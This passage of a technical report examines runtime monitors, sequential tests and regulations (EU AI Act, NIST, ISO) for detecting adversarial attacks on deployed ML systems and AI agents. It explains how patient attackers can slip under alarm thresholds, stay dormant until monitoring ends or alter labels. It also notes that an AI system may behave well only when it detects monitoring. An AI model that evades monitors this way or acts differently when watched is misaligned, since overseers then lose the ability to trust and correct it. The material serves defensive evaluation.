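Labelling takes the most time. At five minutes per input, 314 inputs take about 26 hours. Dolin and colleagues suggest reducing the number of labels needed by checking the results in stages and by active labelling, in which software selects the most useful inputs to label. But active labelling often relies on the model's uncertainty, which an attacker can manipulate, so an operator who uses it should also keep a separate random sample.

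### Similar inputs with different outputs

Some runtime checks look for inconsistency and need no labels. ConfGuard checks an engine's predicted life against a physical rule, but most systems have no such law. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general tool called Clemont, which stores every input and output. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches for past inputs within a distance ε of it that led to a different output. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and shows them to a person.

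A violation proves that the model is not robust everywhere, whatever the true labels are. It doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong, or even that either is, since two similar inputs can belong to different classes. Finding no violations proves little, because the inputs that would expose a weakness may not have arrived.

Gupta and colleagues fed models a series of images, some of which they had altered on purpose. They compared the worst and best models on each dataset:

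| Dataset | Largest change | Violation rate, ordinary or weaker model | Violation rate, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.948 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.344 | 0.316 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.767 | 0.186 |

The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions. If read as fractions, the CIFAR-10 figures match the accuracy that RobustBench's ordinary and leading models lose under attack, about 95 and 20 percentage points respectively.

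These matches also suggest that the monitor received both the original and the altered version of most images. A real attacker can keep the original out of the system, and two unrelated photographs are almost never within 8/255 of each other at every pixel, so Clemont would usually find no match. It seems better suited to systems that receive near-duplicates anyway, such as video frames or repeated readings from one pump. It might also catch an attacker who tests many versions of one input on the live system.

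Processing time and memory use depend on the size and number of inputs. A search tree split over 16 threads took 1.87 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and 0.62 seconds per ImageNet image. The ImageNet run used 65 gigabytes of memory for only 10,000 images. Comparing each new input with every stored one was faster on these short runs, but it takes longer as the system stores more inputs.

Gupta and colleagues also tested images with ordinary corruption, such as blur. For these images, they measured similarity with a separate network that compares the images' content. The violation rate mostly fell as the corruption got worse, except when they changed the contrast. They suspect that the monitor no longer counts a heavily corrupted image as similar to the original, so a different output is no longer a violation. An operator could misread the falling rate as an improvement, and an attacker could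 use the same effect by making changes larger than ε.

### Tests that run continuously

Repeatedly testing the results of audits and runtime checks makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing is wrong, a daily test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has about a 95% chance of raising at least one within 60 days. A sequential test limits the risk over the whole period, however often the operator looks at the results.

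Let p₀ be the highest error rate the operator considers normal and r a higher rate worth detecting. The evidence M starts at 1. After each checked output, the test multiplies M by

- r / p₀ if the output is wrong
- (1 − r) / (1 − p₀) if it is right

With p₀ = 5% and r = 10%, an error doubles M and a correct output multiplies it by 0.947. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is exactly 1 before rounding. M then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The probability of a false alarm at M = 1/α is therefore at most α, no matter how many times M is checked. This holds even if the results aren't independent, as long as the error rate stays at or below p₀ at every step when there is no attack.

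This test raises an alarm after roughly 50 checked outputs if the error rate rises to 15%, and after about 145 if it rises to 10%. But below about 7.2%, the test statistic M tends to shrink, so an attacker who keeps the error rate at 7% will probably never trigger the alarm.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, fixes this by averaging M over many values of r between p₀ and 1. If the system stops permanently at the alarm, the number of errors above the normal rate in H checked outputs can't exceed

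√( ½H × ( ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀) ) ) + 1

for any H of at least 8. This holds against every attacker, including one who can see M. With p₀ and α both at 5%, the limit is about 26 excess errors in 100 outputs, which is weak, and about 292 in 10,000, or 2.9%. Small attacks still take a long time to detect. For the rise from 5% to 5.9%, the averaged test would need something like 10,000 labelled outputs.

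Both guarantees depend on correct labels of which outputs were wrong, so an attacker who can alter the labels can keep M low. The limit on excess errors covers only the outputs the operator checks, so predicting which ones will be checked helps an attacker as much here as in an audit.

Monitoring has to continue after a system passes its assessment. Singh proves that no certificate can cover behaviour after observation ends, because an attacker who stays inactive until then is indistinguishable from no attacker.

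He tested the averaged monitor on AI agents in 48 simulated deployments, each with 24 task opportunities, against an attacker who knew the rule and could see M. The averaged monitor reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment, while a monitor using a single value of r reduced them to 4.71. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack, but this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

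The averaged monitor permanently stopped 45 of the 48 deployments under attack, and the average number of tasks carried out fell from 24.00 to 12.21. Much of the drop in violations came from doing fewer tasks. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The attacker also committed fewer violations per task, about 0.31 instead of 0.50. Violations that happened before the alarm still count in full, so this monitor is a poor fit for systems where a single failure is irreversible. An attacker who wants to shut the system down can also do so by triggering the alarm.

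## What do laws and standards ask operators to measure?

Operators can use certificates and hidden audits, but many will measure only what a law or contract requires. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act, which calls a system's operator the deployer and the company that develops or sells the system the provider. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring.

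### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in the AI Act

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets three requirements for a high-risk system:

- It must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use.
- It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backups and fail-safe plans can contribute to this robustness.
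- It must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

The Act therefore treats crafted perturbations as a cybersecurity issue and uses "robustness" mainly for ordinary faults. A provider could test a model with random sensor noise and call it robust in this sense. The linear classifier with 3,072 weak inputs would pass that test, even though crafted changes of the same size defeat it.

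After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The provider must therefore monitor resistance to crafted inputs, but neither article names an indicator for it.

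### Could a provider declare clean accuracy alone?

Suppose a provider built a high-risk product on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from RobustBench, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Article 15 doesn't specify the conditions under which the provider must measure accuracy, so declaring 94.78% would seem to satisfy that duty.

The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that "accuracy" in the Act means a set of quality measures, not just the share of correct outputs. A provider may therefore also have to declare precision or the detection rate, but it can calculate these from unaltered inputs too.

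Other parts of the Act require more. The classifier would still have to resist attacks, and if outsiders could alter its inputs, a provider who knew its robust accuracy was 0% would struggle to argue that it did. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected performance. Small crafted changes that defeat the model on every image seem to be such a circumstance.

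A provider probably can't comply with the whole Act by measuring only clean accuracy, unless it can argue that crafted inputs are not a relevant risk. But it can still declare clean accuracy, and the warning beside that figure doesn't have to include a perturbation budget or accuracy under attack. A sentence such as "deliberately altered images may reduce accuracy" might be enough.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also does not clearly cover every attacker. A supplier that alters test images to make its own model look good is not a third party, though other rules may forbid the deception. A student who disguises an AI-written essay is authorised to submit essays to the school's detector, so the phrase may not cover her.

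Some providers can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, repeats that law's rule that a product meeting its essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. A deployer would have to check whether the declaration covers crafted inputs.

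### Later dates and missing standards

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed Article 15 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026:

| High-risk systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

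The postponement covers the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it has little practical effect until those sections apply.

Many systems will remain outside these rules for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could buy a new device in 2029 whose maker never had to comply with Article 15. The Omnibus also moves machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add corresponding requirements, including monitoring after sale, to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. A system that only improves efficiency is not a safety component, so a pump detector sold only to cut maintenance costs would probably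 not be high-risk on that ground.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn broad duties such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into specific tests. European standards bodies write them, and once the EU has published a standard's reference, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in these standards, in guidance and in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. As of the Omnibus in July 2026, no harmonised standard specified whether a provider must report accuracy under attack.

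Guidance on monitoring is also still to come. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first new deadline.

### What NIST found about monitoring

The US standards institute NIST has no power to impose such duties. Its report AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, records the problems that practitioners face when they monitor deployed systems. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 participants. It puts the total at over 250, though these counts add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the researchers did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. The result was six categories of monitoring:

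| Category | Main question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure provide consistent service? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, with high-quality outputs? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

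Degradation and missing labels both come under functionality. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and wanted a performance baseline and a threshold for triggering a review. Both are hard to use without correct answers to compare outputs with, and participants reported a lack of good datasets for this. Some kinds of decline take a long time to appear, so the operator has to compare records over long periods.

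Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specific to security, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself. A model may behave well when it detects monitoring. Outside attackers appear mainly in the wider discussion, for example in a warning that organisations may lack the expertise to identify attacks on AI. Some participants named Goodhart's law as a major challenge, but the report doesn't examine how an attacker could manipulate a particular metric.

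Separating functionality from security could mislead an operator who assigns them to different teams. If crafted inputs lower accuracy, the functionality team may mistake the drop for drift and retrain the model without telling the security team. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and one participant said it was unclear what to do with an anomaly after finding it.

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues deal directly with outside attackers. They consider the most resilient defences against crafted inputs to be adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a model's behaviour. All three involve a tradeoff with accuracy and need extra computation, so Vassilev and colleagues regard resisting such inputs without losing accuracy as an open problem. An operator who follows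 the taxonomy should expect some risk to remain after installing a defence.

### What ISO requires of an assessor

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness more broadly than the AI Act does, as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so their 24029 series on neural networks describes ways to assess robustness under chosen ones. Part 1 is an overview. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove that a property holds within stated limits. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which test samples and can find failures but can't prove there are none.

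The draft of Part 3 that ISO (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025 explicitly includes crafted inputs in robustness. It sets out these steps for an assessor:

1. Define the conditions in which the system is meant to work and the perturbations it should withstand, with their type, range and intensity.
2. Set a threshold for each test in advance and justify it.
3. Measure performance under each perturbation separately where possible, and under meaningful combinations.
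4. In use, regularly collect representative data and check the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

For crafted inputs, the assessor sets the largest allowed perturbation and measures the share of inputs that the system misclassifies. The draft suggests common attacks that follow the model's gradient in one step or many. It doesn't require an adaptive attack or evidence that the chosen attack could find a failure.

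This omission matters because the draft tells the assessor to consider a system robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. The accuracy of one defence that Croce and Hein tested fell by only four points under a gradient attack with the usual loss function, but fell to zero under a gradient attack with a different one. With a threshold of ten points, an assessor who ran only the first attack would have to call the defence robust.

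The draft also suggests measuring the model's uncertainty using entropy, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one class. ISO treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. This measure works poorly under attack, because a crafted input can make a model both wrong and more confident.

Some systems are robust only because they hand control to a person when they detect unusual inputs. For these systems, the draft has the assessor test how well they detect such inputs. The draft doesn't specifically require a test with inputs altered to avoid detection, although many detectors fail such tests.

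### Does any text require a threat model?

The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Status | What it requires about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, from 2027 and 2028 | Disclosure of known and foreseeable circumstances that affect performance, in no set form |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Research report | Nothing |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary guidance | Nothing, but it supplies terms for an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities |
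| ISO draft, Part 3 | Voluntary standard, not yet final in December 2025 | The type and size of the changes, but not what the attacker knows about the defences |

None of the rules in the table requires operators to state the full threat model under which a monitoring figure holds. The ISO draft comes closest, since an assessor who follows it must document the perturbations and the threshold. A monthly report that gives only "accuracy 94%, false-positive rate 1%" would not clearly break any of these rules.

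A law can reasonably leave out the details of testing, because attacks change faster than legislation and a test that suits a medical scanner may make no sense for a hiring system. It could still require every provider to state its assumptions about attackers, without prescribing a test. A provider could state that it assumed no attacker, and the deployer would then know that the reported figure doesn't account for attacks.

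### Linking a figure to its conditions

A safety case is a good place to record such assumptions. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for building one. A team lists the ways AI could make the system unsafe, such as lack of robustness, and divides each concern into specific goals. It then writes true-or-false requirements and collects evidence for each at a suitable stage of development or use.

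Their example is a driverless regional train with a neural network that marks which pixels in a camera image show the track. They measure the network's performance with intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true track divided by the number in either. If the two tracks contain 1,000 pixels each and share 800, the score is 800 / 1,200, or 0.67.

Schnitzer and colleagues don't give the network a single robustness score. They list conditions such as sensor noise, bad weather, poor light and dust on the lens, and require

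performance on Dᵢ ≥ vᵢ, for every condition i

where Dᵢ is a set of test images showing that condition and vᵢ is a threshold that safety, AI and railway experts choose in advance. Each figure in the safety case therefore belongs to a named condition. Because the list may be incomplete, the method also includes a search for unknown conditions that make the network fail.

In its risk analysis, the project team judged it extremely unlikely that anyone would craft inputs to hijack the train, so it ran no attacks. The requirement is instead a written argument for leaving attacks out, which experts in safety, AI and railways must approve. Readers of the robustness figures can see that they rest on the assumption that there is no attacker.

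The argument is open to challenge. Schnitzer and colleagues also say the benefit of testing and strengthening models against attacks is still questionable, but they cite a 2017 paper, and later work has produced measurable gains from adversarial training. A low probability may also not be enough when a single failure could be a disaster. But because the assumption is in writing, a reviewer can dispute it, and the operator can revisit it if outsiders gain access to the camera feed.

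The same method can cover attackers that an operator can't rule out. Suppose an airline using the ConfGuard maintenance agent decides that attacks may cause needless maintenance on at most 5% of healthy data windows. It could write a separate requirement for each attacker. With the physical rule in place, an attacker with one attempt succeeded on 4.6% of windows, which meets the limit, but a patient attacker succeeded on 63.8%. The airline would need a better defence or an approved argument that nobody could alter the sensor data for the four or more windows that the patient attack takes.

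Monitoring figures could carry the same labels. If the physical rule normally sends 3% of decisions to a person, a rate that stays at 3% suggests the monitor is working as expected on unaltered data. The safety case should also record that a steady rate doesn't rule out a patient attacker, because the monitor can miss that attacker's changes.
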